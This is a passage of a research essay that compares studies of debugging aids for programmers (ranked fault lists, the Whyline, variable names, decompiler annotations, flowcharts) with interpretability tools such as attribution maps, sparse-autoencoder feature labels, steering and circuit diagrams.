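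NanoXML was the harder task. Ten students completed it, compared with 18 for Tetris. Parnin and Orso had expected the list to help more on the harder task, but it didn't. One possible reason is that the NanoXML error message came with a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the error. This gave the students a place to start even without the list.

Parnin and Orso then gave ten more students the list for both tasks, with the ranks altered for half of the students. Moving the faulty NanoXML line up from rank 83 to rank 16 did not help, as those students took 18:30 on average, compared with 15:12 for students with the original list. Moving the faulty Tetris line down from rank 7 to rank 35 raised the average from 10:12 to 12:36. Neither difference was significant, but with about five people in each group, only a very large effect would have been. Four of the students with the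 lowered Tetris line made up for the lower rank by visiting a line near the top of the list that happened to be in the same function as the fault.

Rank might matter less than expected because students jumped around the list instead of working steadily down it. In the logs from the main experiment, they skipped at least one entry in 37 percent of their moves and changed direction about ten times each on average. Many said they scanned the list for a line that might confirm what they already suspected, as Brooks's theory of hypotheses predicts. For Tetris, they could look for words such as "rotation" or "square". For NanoXML, filtering the list by "colon" or "index" would have brought the faulty line into the top five, but the plugin had no search, and several students gave up on the list after too many false positives.

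Recognising the fault was harder still. Ten students clicked on the faulty line in the list, but only one stopped using the list then. The other nine did not realise they had found the fault and kept using the list for another ten minutes on average.

Although the times don't reflect it, the list helped students fix the fault rather than just its symptom. Several students without the list made the Tetris symptom go away by changing the code that rotates blocks, but left the real fault, a wrong setting for the square block, in place. Nobody who used the list to fix Tetris did this.

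### Later experiments that disagree

Two experiments from 2016 came to opposite conclusions. *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* had 207 participants and 17 debugging tasks. Ranked lists tended not to make debugging more efficient, and may have made participants slightly worse at detecting faults. Participants mostly skimmed the lines the tool had pinpointed.

Xia, Bao and colleagues objected in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* that this experiment used students and tiny programs with planted faults. They recruited 36 professionals with three to four years' experience and gave each four real faults from Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. A third had an accurate list with the faulty line in the top five, a third had a mediocre list with it between sixth and tenth place, and a third had no list.

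| List | Faults fixed | Average time for a successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty line in places 1 to 5 | 98% | 11 minutes |
| Faulty line in places 6 to 10 | 94% | 16 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26 minutes |

These are large effects, and rank clearly mattered in this experiment. Three quarters of the professionals with a list checked its first five lines in order, but only a third continued in order to the sixth. That could explain why moving a line from rank 83 to rank 16 had made no difference, since hardly anyone would have trusted the list long enough to reach either rank.

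But Xia and colleagues made these lists themselves instead of using a real tool's output. They shuffled lines that the tests had run and put the faulty one where they wanted it, always among the ten lines shown. The experiment therefore measures how much a reliable tool would help. Tarantula was not reliable in this sense, since it ranked the NanoXML fault 83rd.

All but one of the 24 professionals who had a list set breakpoints on the first few lines listed, ran the failing test, and checked the variables' values each time the program stopped. One fault was a division, `dim / 2`, that rounded its result to a whole number. None of the three people without a list found it, because the program was full of arithmetic. All three with the accurate list fixed it in 7 to 17 minutes. One of them used the list to find the line but understood the fault from the value. He said that he had stopped at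 the line and suddenly seen a whole number where there should have been a fraction.

*Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization* (de Souza, Lauretto and colleagues, 2023) reports a more recent experiment, which used a real tool. Each of 26 participants looked for one fault with a ranked list and another without. Twelve found the fault with the list and five without it, but the difference in time was not significant. Across both conditions, participants reached the faulty line in 25 sessions and found the fault in 17 of them, so about a third of the time reaching the line wasn't enough. In the other 27 sessions, they never reached the line and didn't find the fault.

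De Souza and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gouveia and colleagues in which all 20 participants with a visual fault localisation tool found the fault, compared with 7 of 20 without it. The later studies show that programmers do benefit from a good list, especially in large programs where most of the work is finding the right place. This makes the blanket pessimism that some readers drew from Parnin and Orso hard to defend. Marked locations had no significant effect in the tiny programs that Alaboudi and LaToza used. Later work still supports the finding that many people look straight at a fault without recognising it.

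Good lists are also becoming easier to produce. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line faults in short Python programs and asked AI agents to name the faulty line. The agents were right 98.2 to 99.9 percent of the time, given only the code and a description of the task. The programs were mostly under 20 lines long, so this is weak evidence about a project of 90,000 lines. Where a tool names the right line nearly every time, any remaining difficulty is in understanding that line.

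Programmers seem to know that being shown where a bug is may not be enough. For *How Developers Diagnose and Repair Software Bugs*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues surveyed 180 people, mostly professional developers. Most had never used a fault localisation tool like Tarantula. When asked what a tool of their own design should do, 40 percent wanted it to point out suspicious code, but 56 percent wanted more than a location, such as the chain of events that led to the error.

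### Following scent and asking why

Information foraging theory offers one explanation for why programmers jump around an ordered list instead of working down it. The theory compares a person looking for information to an animal hunting by smell. *How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) applies it to debugging. The programmer is the predator, and the prey is whatever they need to know to fix the fault. Cues are words and other visible signs in the code. Scent is the programmer's sense of how likely a cue is to lead to the prey. Topology is the network of links along which the programmer can move, such as the link from a function's name to its definition.

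Scent exists only in the programmer's head, so Lawrance and colleagues estimate it by comparing the words of the fault report with the words around each link. They first give each word a weight:

weight = (relative frequency of the word in the text) × log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

A word that is frequent in one text but rare elsewhere gets a high weight. Scent is the cosine similarity of the two texts' weights, which is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if their weights are proportional. One fault report in the study was about "HTML entities in titles". A participant who found the function `getTitle` said "GetTitle, there we go!" and immediately formed a hypothesis about the fault.

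Lawrance and colleagues recorded ten professionals at IBM as they worked on two reports about an 80,520-line newsreader. The professionals made roughly four times as many remarks about scent (cues to where relevant code might be) as about hypotheses. A computer model based on scent also predicted where they would go next in the code more accurately than comparable models without scent. Lawrance and colleagues conclude that a theory of navigation does not need to include hypotheses.

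Counts of remarks can't support a claim this strong. A programmer may voice one hypothesis and then spend twenty minutes following cues that matter only because of it. The two theories are also not far apart, since Lawrance and colleagues say that cues are closely related to Brooks's beacons. In a fault localisation tool, a suspiciousness score is an artificial cue that competes with the words in the code for the programmer's attention. A programmer who has just read the fault report is likely to skip top-ranked lines that don't look relevant.

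Amy Ko and Brad Myers took a different approach to the same problem. In their view programmers waste time because debugging tools make them guess which code is responsible before they can examine anything, and they usually guess wrong. In 2009, Ko and Myers, in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, described a tool that lets programmers start from the program's output instead. It works like this:

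1. The programmer runs the program, makes the problem happen, and quits. The Whyline keeps a recording.
2. In the recording, the programmer goes to the moment when something went wrong and clicks on it, for example on a line drawn in the wrong colour.
3. A menu offers questions about that object, such as why the line has this colour. There are also "why didn't" questions, about things that should have happened.
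4. For a "why did" question, the Whyline traces backwards through the recording and displays the events that caused the output, each linked to its code. For a "why didn't" question, it displays the code that never ran and the decision that bypassed it.
5. The programmer can ask a follow-up question about any event, such as where a value came from.

In a small painting program, this leads from the wrongly coloured line to the code that created its colour. That code reads the green slider twice and never reads the blue one. People in an earlier study took a median of 10 minutes to find this fault, mostly by searching for the word "color".

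Ko and Myers tested the Whyline on 20 master's students with two real faults from a 150,000-line program. Half used the Whyline and half used breakpoints in an otherwise identical interface. On the first task, all ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three of the ten others, and the Whyline users were twice as fast. On the harder second task, four Whyline users succeeded and none of the others did, with no difference in speed. An earlier version for Alice, a beginners' programming language, cut debugging time by a factor of eight in one study. The master's students hardly ever asked "why didn't" questions, which were slow to process, so the gains they showed come from "why did" questions.

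The comparison is limited because the samples were small and neither group could test a guess by editing the program, as programmers commonly do. But the result fits the foraging theory rather well. A ranked list adds scent to places in a program, while the Whyline adds paths between them, each following something that happened in the recorded run.

Ko and Myers found that the Whyline was better at leading people to the faulty function than at helping them see what was wrong with it. The tool traces causes but contains no information about what the program was meant to do.

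### What people learn from attribution maps

Before asking whether people find attribution maps useful, researchers had to check whether the maps depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image classifier, replaced its parameters with random numbers one layer after another, and recomputed the map each time. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what the model has learned. Some popular methods failed. Guided backpropagation, for example, still produced crisp outlines of the object in the picture, while maps based on the plain gradient changed.

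A gradient-times-input map can show the shape of an object even when the model's parameters are random. The method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so a pixel with the value zero gets an attribution of zero whatever the gradient is. If the picture is a white digit on a black background, with black stored as zero, the map will always be blank outside the digit. A user would see the digit's shape and could easily conclude that the model had recognised it.

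In a later user study, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were fit for use. The researchers had deliberately made some of the classifiers defective, so this was a known-answer task. Participants mostly failed to identify the defective models from the attribution maps, and judged by whether the predicted breeds looked right. Much like the students who didn't recognise the faulty line, they had relevant evidence in front of them but relied on something else.

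The next three large studies all used image classifiers but asked different things of people:

- Nguyen and colleagues (2021) had 320 lay people and 11 experts decide whether to accept a classifier's answers. On ordinary photographs, maps were no more effective than showing similar pictures from the training data. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with maps made the combined decisions less accurate than the classifier's own.
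- HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues with nearly 1,000 participants, tested two methods that produce heat maps of the picture and two that compare parts of it with typical examples learned in training. The explanations made people trust the model even when it was wrong, and did not let them tell right predictions from wrong ones.
- Colin and colleagues (2022) had 1,150 participants study a classifier's answers, with or without maps, and then predict its answers to new pictures. Maps helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and when it sorted leaves by details that untrained people don't know. No method helped with two easily confused kinds of fox, which Colin and colleagues had picked because the classifier made mistakes on them.

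The third study is the most encouraging of the three, and it comes closest to measuring understanding, because anyone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) systematically reviews 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. Some found that the maps improved performance, more found no effect, and worse performance was not uncommon. Maps led people to assume that the model was right and to agree with it even when it was wrong or uncertain. People also could not always tell from the maps whether the model had relied on the intended parts of the picture, although maps seem best suited to showing this. Results varied widely with the task, the images and the people.

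More recent evidence on text is more favourable, though it concerns explanations more broadly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people used a model's help to spot deceptive texts. All three types of explanation reliably made people more accurate. But people can get better at this without learning anything about the model. An explanation that draws attention to a telling phrase helps them judge the text, even if they have no idea how the model processed that phrase.

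So there is no general answer to whether attribution maps help. For pictures, studies most often find no effect, and the clearest successes come from tasks where knowing where to look is almost enough to answer the question.

### Where the parallel holds

In studies of both programmers and attribution maps, people who have been shown the right place often fail to draw the right conclusion from it. The successes are also similar, in that the place itself reveals much of the problem. A programmer who stopped at `dim / 2` could see the mistake in the value, and someone who learns that a classifier relies on the background instead of the wolf has understood most of what is wrong with it. The Dallas example is different because the steps from "Dallas" to "Austin" aren't in the prompt.

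Fault localisation, however, marks part of the program, whereas an attribution map marks part of the model's input. An attribution map for NanoXML would highlight the characters in the XML file that set off the error, and the programmer would still have to search all 4,408 lines of the program. The closest equivalent of a suspiciousness ranking for a network is a ranking of its layers or features by their effect on the output, which researchers can get by repeating activation patching at many places. The results on fault localisation should therefore transfer better to displays of patching results than to attribution maps, though nobody seems to have tested this on users.

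Programmers also find out sooner when they are wrong. If they change the suspicious line and the test still fails, they know they haven't fixed the fault. A misleading list mostly wastes their time, and they may soon stop trusting it, as several students did with NanoXML. Someone misled by an attribution map gets no such signal and can go on believing a wrong conclusion. That may be why people with poor lists gave up on them, while people with uninformative maps often went on to agree with the model.

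The professionals used each highlighted line in their lists as a place to set a breakpoint and look at values, and didn't expect the highlight itself to explain anything. This is the most useful precedent for designers. An attribution map could support the same habit if it let users click on a highlighted word, change it or patch the activity it produces, and immediately see how the output changes.

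## Being given a name: identifiers in code and labels on features

Ranked lists and attribution maps show people where to look, but people must still work out what they are looking at. A name also suggests what it is. Programmers choose names, called identifiers, for variables, functions and other parts of their code. The names given to features in a network are called labels, and a language model usually writes them.

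*Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017) reports that identifiers make up about a third of the words and symbols in large open-source projects, and about two thirds of the characters. Comments and design documents are often missing or out of date, so identifiers are often the beacons readers trust most. A reader who sees a variable called `invoiceTotal` gets a hypothesis about the code without having to think of one.

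A program runs the same way if someone renames `invoiceTotal` to `x` or `customerAge`, so no test fails when a name is wrong. Likewise, a network computes the same thing whatever people call its features. People also name things differently. Avidan and Feitelson cite work by Furnas and colleagues, who found that two people naming the same object chose the same term less than a fifth of the time.

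### What accurate names are worth

*Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory* (Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, 2007) tested 128 people, from students to programmers with decades of experience. The researchers removed the comments from 12 functions of 8 to 36 lines and made three versions of each, with different names for the variables. In a function that finds prime numbers, for example, one variable was `isPrimeNumber`, `isPriNum` or `pn`. Participants read a function for a minute or two and then described its purpose from memory. Two of the researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 5.

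| Names in the code | Average mark for the description | Average confidence (5 = very sure) |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Abbreviations | 3.72 | 3.55 |
| Full words | 3.91 | 3.68 |

Marks were significantly lower with single letters than with the other two kinds of name, which did not differ significantly from each other. The effect also depended on the code. The difference was significant for only three of the 12 functions when each was analysed separately. Single letters didn't lower the marks for quicksort, a sorting method that most computer science students learn, apparently because readers recognised it from its structure.

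Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), measured how quickly 72 professional C# developers found mistakes in 15-line functions. One function, for example, should have joined two lists end to end but put each item of the second list in the wrong place. The developers found 0.78 mistakes per minute when the names were full words, 0.65 with abbreviations and 0.66 with single letters, so they were about 19 percent faster with words. When they only had to find a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, the type of name made no significant difference. This suggests that full-word names help programmers understand code rather than just read it.

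The speed gain probably underestimates how much names help, because a comment above each function gave its purpose and explained every variable. Developers whose code used full words as names spent less time on these comments. But Hofmeister and colleagues excluded people who failed to find a mistake after three attempts, so their experiment can't show whether good names prevent failure.

The two experiments had different results for abbreviations, which Hofmeister and colleagues attribute to how each team shortened the words. `isPriNum` still contains most of its meaning, whereas Hofmeister's team had shortened `request` to `rqs`. *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021), a research summary on the website It Will Never Work in Theory, compares their result with Scanniello and colleagues' four experiments on fixing faults, which had 100 participants in total. It concludes that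 the choice between abbreviations and full words is probably "not worth worrying about".

It is less clear who benefits most from good names. In the experiment by Lawrie and colleagues, uninformative names did more harm to people who were less comfortable with the programming languages. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports the opposite pattern. Its 88 Java developers found mistakes about 14 percent faster with more descriptive names, but the effect was clear only among the more experienced developers.

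### Names that are worse than letters

All these experiments compared accurate names with less informative ones. Avidan and Feitelson meant to do the same, but some of the names they used turned out to be misleading. They took six methods (functions) from popular Java libraries, removed each method's own name, and asked nine professional developers what the method did. For each method, one group saw the original variable names from the start. The other group began with `a`, `b`, `c` and so on, and got the real names later, in two stages.

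For three methods, the original names helped a lot. People who had them took 2 to 7 minutes to understand a method that finds the first of several pieces of text, while those who started with letters in place of names took 12.5 to 22. Good names also made people notice details. In a method that reverses part of a list, everyone who started with letters missed that the range excludes its end index until they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`.

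For two other methods, the group that began with letters did better. One of these methods takes a text and two strings, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and replaces each character of the text that appears in `searchChars` with the character at the same position in `replaceChars`. Given "hello", "ho" and "jy", it turns *h* into *j* and *o* into *y*, and returns "jelly". Three of the four people who saw the names from the start soon decided that the method replaced the whole first string with the second. That would leave "hello" unchanged, because it doesn't contain "ho". One of them looked further and changed his mind, but the other two kept their wrong answer. Everyone who had begun with letters got it right.

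The other method shortens a text by replacing its middle. One of its variables is misspelled `targetSting` and holds a number, not a string. Of the participants who saw the original names from the start, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer. Everyone who had begun with letters in place of the names again succeeded.

These results come from a handful of people, and Avidan and Feitelson did not test the wrong answers statistically. But they hadn't chosen the methods for their bad names, and noticed the problem only during the experiment. In *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), Feitelson warns other experimenters that names that look fine to them may mislead participants.

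Both groups saw the misleading names, but the people who began with letters saw them only after studying the code without them. The harm may therefore come from seeing the name first and interpreting the code in light of it. In a fifth method, everyone who began with letters looked up the documentation of an unfamiliar function that the code used, while nobody who had the names from the start did. Those who had the names still answered correctly, so the names had saved them work. When a name is misleading, readers who rely on it in the same way skip the lines that contradict it.

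### Being told which algorithm the code implements

A feature label describes a whole unit in a few words, so it is more like a comment above a function than like a variable name. In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension*, Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy (2025) tested such comments on 56 students, academics and professional developers. The participants worked on a trading system for a supermarket chain. For half of them, a comment above the relevant code named the algorithm, such as "Levenshtein Distance", and linked to its Wikipedia article. All participants could search the web.

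The median score was 32.25 out of 40.5 with the labels and 26.25 without, an improvement of about 23 percent (p = 0.040). But the labels accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 56 percent for programming experience. The labels didn't affect how long people took, perhaps because many used all the time they had.

People with medium experience gained most, 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.1 for the least experienced and 2.3 for the most experienced. Neumüller and colleagues suggest that experts often recognised the algorithm anyway, and that the exercises may have overwhelmed some beginners even with the labels. A name is most useful to someone who knows the concept but wouldn't have recognised it in the code. This could also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about who benefits from names.

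Every label in this experiment named the right algorithm, so the experiment didn't test the effect of wrong labels. But two of the four exercises contained a deliberate fault. One was a version of quicksort that left some items unsorted. People knew from the label what the code should do, and some of them compared it with the standard algorithm step by step. A feature label can't help in this way, because nobody designed the feature to do anything, so there is no standard version to compare it with.

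### Machine-written names in decompiled programs

Reverse engineers often use a decompiler, which turns a binary back into something like source code. It can rebuild loops and branches, but the original variable names are usually missing, so it fills in placeholders such as `a1` and `v5`. In *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021) trained a system called DIRTY to predict each variable's name and its type, meaning the kind of data it holds. DIRTY recovered the original names 66.4 percent of the time and the original types 75.8 percent of the time.

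That score measures similarity to the original code, not whether the names help anyone. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DIRTY's names and types helped 40 people with experience of reverse engineering, 30 of them students. Each person answered two questions about each of four functions, and saw each function with either DIRTY's names and types or the decompiler's own. Overall, DIRTY made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly or how fast they were.

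DIRTY clearly did harm on one question, which this average doesn't show. The question was about `postorder`, a function that visits every item in a tree of data and calls another function on each one. Its three arguments are the tree, the function to call and some extra data, and participants had to say which was which. DIRTY's names were sensible, but two were in the wrong places. It named the extra data `cmp`, a common abbreviation for a comparison function, and gave it a matching type. The argument holding the function to call was named `e`. Almost everyone with the plain decompiler output answered correctly, but nearly half of those with DIRTY's names got it wrong (p = 0.011).

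The correct answer could be worked out from the line `ret = (e)(cmp, t)`, because only a function can appear in the position of `e`. Participants who answered correctly had typically looked at how the code used each argument. One wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use." Those who answered incorrectly had mostly trusted the names, and one explained that "the main giveaway is the naming".

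Across all the functions, people who answered incorrectly also rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than people who answered correctly. Yang and colleagues read this as a sign that users need training in scepticism. But answering the questions could partly explain the ratings, because people gave them afterwards, and someone who has just noticed a mistake in the types is likely to rate them lower. Users' opinions were a poor guide to whether the names helped. They clearly preferred DIRTY's names to the placeholders. On another function, people with DIRTY's output did better but often complained that its types had hindered them.

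Yang and colleagues also found that the usual measures of similarity to the original names did not predict how well people understood the code. This is weak evidence because they compared only four functions. But DIRTY's mistake in `postorder` shows why such a measure can fail, since a set of names can contain the right words and still mislead readers if two of the names are in the wrong places.

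*Decompiling the Synergy*, a broader study of language models as helpers in reverse engineering, observed 48 people for more than 109 hours and also reported both benefits and harms.

### How a feature gets its label

Researchers make most feature labels with a procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced for single neurons in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Run the model over a large body of text and record how active the feature is at every word.
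2. Collect the snippets in which the feature is most active.
3. Ask a language model to describe in a few words what these snippets have in common.
4. Give the description to another language model, ask it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and score the label by how well the predictions match the feature's real activity.

The first step can mislead because the examples depend on the text they are drawn from. Bolukbasi and colleagues warned of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models in this way. They found that the strongest examples for a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. The same was true of directions that combine several neurons, and a feature is such a direction. Bolukbasi and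 colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the way BERT represents text and partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of English, and they recommended checking any interpretation on several collections.

The second step removes context. A display usually shows only a few words on either side of the one where the feature is most active, but the feature may depend on something earlier in the text. The five doctoral students who tried SAEfarer, the feature browser in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, often wanted to see the whole text. When users copy a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature may not respond as it did in the original text.

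Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) encountered the same problem on a larger scale in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They kept a feature only if they could find at least 15 examples of it in 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) and at least 90 percent of the shortened snippets still activated it. In a sparse autoencoder with a million features, these criteria excluded 79 percent.

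In the third step, the language model tends to write descriptions that are too broad. Tian and colleagues showed a language model examples and asked it to write new texts that would activate a given feature. The new texts were less likely to activate the feature when the model was also given its automatic label. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists other faults that researchers have found in labels, including wrong meanings and wording too general to tell one feature from another.

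A label that is too broad can still get a high score in the fourth step. Suppose a feature is active only on text about penalty kicks, and its label is "football". If the test mixes snippets that activate the feature with random text, a model that relies on "football" will get almost everything right, because very little random text is about football. Only passages about football that don't mention penalty kicks would expose the mistake. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma and colleagues therefore look for sentences that closely resemble a feature's examples but don't activate it. They also revise labels in several rounds.

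SAEVerbalizer describes features without using the snippets. Meng and colleagues add a feature's direction to the internal activity of a language model that they have trained to describe such directions. In the best of their main configurations, the description matched the existing label for 52 to 81 percent of features, depending on the test set. In the smallest model, agreement was sometimes as low as 4 percent. But the existing labels came from snippets, so, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, a matching description isn't necessarily correct. Features have no original names, so these descriptions can't be checked the way Chen and colleagues checked DIRTY's guesses, by comparing them with names that programmers had chosen.

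### Precision and sensitivity

A label can fit everything a user sees and still be a poor description of the feature. Two measures make the problem clearer:

precision = (active words that fit the label) / (all words on which the feature is active)

sensitivity = (active words that fit the label) / (all words in the text that fit the label)

Suppose a feature is active on 100 words in a text, and 90 of them fit its label. The text contains 900 words in total that fit the label.

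| | Fits the label | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 10 |
| Feature inactive | 810 | All other words |

The precision is 90 / 100, or 90 percent, and the sensitivity is 90 / 900, or 10 percent. A typical display shows only examples from the top row and omits the 810 words that the feature missed, so the label looks excellent.

If a "Texas" feature has high precision, a user who sees it active can infer that the text probably has something to do with Texas. If its sensitivity is low, the user can infer little from seeing it inactive. Someone who sees no activity in a feature labelled "harmful requests" might conclude that a request is harmless, even if the feature misses nine in ten harmful requests.

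Low sensitivity has two possible causes. The label may be too broad for a feature that reliably tracks something narrower, or the label may be as good as any could be, while the feature responds to only some of the cases it seems to be about. One known reason for the second is absorption, where a feature for mathematics, for instance, may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead.

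Tian and colleagues wanted to measure the second cause on its own, so they left labels out. They showed a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new ones also activated it. Their main test used a sparse autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed their filters.

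Most of these features had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6 percent) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 (under 2 percent) to at most a fifth. So a case as extreme as the invented one is rare among features that pass the filters, but nobody knows how common it is among the large majority that don't.

The new texts might have been bad imitations of the original examples, so Tian and colleagues also had people compare the two without telling them which texts were which. The judges rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83 percent of real examples. A person looking at these features would therefore have expected them to activate on the new texts.

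Average sensitivity also fell as sparse autoencoders got larger. Researchers use large ones partly because their features are more specific, so more detailed labels may come with more cases in which a feature unexpectedly fails to respond.

### When a feature is active and what it does

Even a label with perfect precision and sensitivity would describe only when the feature is active, not what it does to the model's output. A programmer could make the same mistake by naming a function after when it is called, such as using `logout` for a function that runs whenever a user logs out but only deletes temporary files.

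Researchers can check a feature's effect by steering, which means adding some amount of the feature's direction to the model's internal activity:

new activity = old activity + *c* × (the feature's direction, scaled to length 1)

A positive *c* strengthens the feature and a negative *c* weakens it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried many values of *c* on a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The feature's label, based on its strongest examples, was "AI self-disclaimer". When they asked the unsteered model questions about its identity, 87.5 percent of its answers contained a disclaimer. At *c* = +1000, none did, although the label suggests that strengthening the feature should produce more disclaimers. At *c* = +500, the model sometimes answered in the tone of a contemplative philosopher instead.

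This is a striking failure, but the steering was strong enough to take the model far outside its normal range, adding 1,000 to activations with an average length of about 1,577. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A label could correctly describe a feature's ordinary role and still fail to predict what happens at such extremes. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. Weakening it removed the disclaimers, as its label would suggest, but the model also began to speak as a collective "we", which nobody could have guessed from the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 highest-ranked features in the Qwen model and found no other coherent switch of this kind, so they can't say how common such switches are.

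Labels also describe features one at a time. In the same Qwen model, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three together turned some of the instructions into sentences with placeholders instead of content. Nothing in the labels suggests that these features are involved in writing a recipe for tomato soup, and their joint role resembles a delocalised plan.

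Other researchers describe features from the model's parameters instead of from text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, take the conversion that the logit lens applies to a layer's activity and apply it to a single feature's direction:

score for each word = (the feature's direction, normalised) × (the matrix that converts activity into word scores)

The highest-scoring words are those the feature directly makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, they include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng count a feature as having this kind of meaning if its ten highest-scoring words are similar in spelling and in meaning, and the scores are concentrated on a few words. On average, about 24 percent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B passed.

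The exact percentages depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng set, which they chose partly by inspecting features by hand. But the features that pass do have the predicted effect. When they switched one off, the score of its top word changed more than it did for a comparable feature that had failed the test. This held in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and the model.

Features that fail the test based on output words may still be useful. Some may influence which earlier words the model attends to, and others may mainly recognise input. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers passed this test, but many passed a similar one based on input words. A short description of a topic may therefore be the wrong kind of label for many features.

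### What a wrong feature label does to a person

Nobody seems to have measured how a wrong feature label affects the conclusions people draw. The study of SAEfarer, for example, did not compare right labels with wrong ones. The work on sensitivity and steering shows that labels can be wrong or incomplete, but not that users are misled by them. So the idea that bad labels mislead people as the names `searchChars` and `cmp` misled programmers is an untested inference.

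The effect may be larger with features. The reverse engineers who trusted `cmp` had the contradicting line of code on their screens. Someone who checks a feature's label usually checks it against the examples that activate the feature most strongly, and the label will nearly always fit these because the language model wrote it by summarising them. On the other hand, people who work with features often know that labels are rough, and many displays let them test a feature on their own text. Experience alone may not keep them from being misled, since everyone in the decompiler study had some practice in reverse engineering.

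A task with known answers could test how labels affect people's understanding of a feature. Some participants would see a correct label, some a plausible wrong one, and some only a number. The number-only group is needed to tell whether a wrong label is worse than none. A fourth group would write down their own guess from the examples before seeing the label, which would test whether the harm comes from seeing the name first. Everyone would then predict where the feature is active in new text and, separately, what changes when someone suppresses it.

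Even before that experiment is run, designers can show the examples first and hide the label until the user asks for it. The extra click could become a nuisance for a user with thousands of features to review, so hiding the label makes most sense for the few features on which a conclusion depends.

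## Reading diagrams: flowcharts, visual programs and circuit diagrams

A feature label describes one unit of a network. To see how several units together produce an answer, users of interpretability tools usually look at a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. Programmers have long drawn similar diagrams of their programs, often assuming that a picture is easier to follow than text. Green and Blackwell's *Thinking about visual programs* (1996) surveyed what computer scientists had written about visual programming and found that the vast majority simply asserted that it would be better.

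### Flowcharts

A flowchart shows a program's control flow, with boxes for steps and arrows for their order. In *Experimental investigations of the utility of detailed flowcharts in programming*, Shneiderman and colleagues (1977) tested in a series of experiments whether detailed flowcharts help people write, understand, debug or modify programs. They found no significant difference between people who used flowcharts and people who didn't. This doesn't rule out a small benefit, but a detailed flowchart mostly repeats information already in the code, so it may have had little to add.

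David Scanlan got a different result in *Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode* (1989). While teaching a data structures course, he had noticed that his students overwhelmingly preferred structured flowcharts to pseudocode, an informal text version of an algorithm. He ran an experiment to check whether they also understood flowcharts better, using conditional logic, or rules about what to do in which case. According to a summary on the software website Modeling Languages, people needed significantly less time to understand the flowcharts. Scanlan thought that flaws in earlier research might have hidden this advantage.

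The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Shneiderman's team tested flowcharts as an aid to programming, whereas Scanlan compared a flowchart with a text description of the same logic. Scanlan also chose material that suits flowcharts, which draw each branch as a separate path. Even so, he wanted methods that "optimally combine graphics and text" rather than a return to flowcharts.

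Diagrams also have little room for words. In *Flowcharts versus program design languages*, Ramsey and colleagues (1983) compared designs that software designers had drawn as flowcharts with designs written in structured text. The written designs were significantly better and described the algorithms in more detail. The flowcharts used more abbreviations and other space-saving devices, which may have made them harder to read. Circuit diagrams have the same problem, since a box with a one-word label may represent a dozen features.

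### Visual programs and the skill of reading them

In a visual programming language such as LabView, the diagram is the program. LabView programs look like electronic circuit diagrams, so of the notations researchers have tested on programmers, LabView's is probably one of the closest to a circuit diagram of a neural network.

Green and Petre (1992), in *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, found that people had more trouble understanding LabView programs than equivalent text. According to Arab's 2017 presentation of the study, this was because people found the structure of the graphics harder to scan than the text. Some of the participants were electronics designers who knew circuit diagrams thoroughly, so inexperience with reading diagrams can't be the whole explanation.

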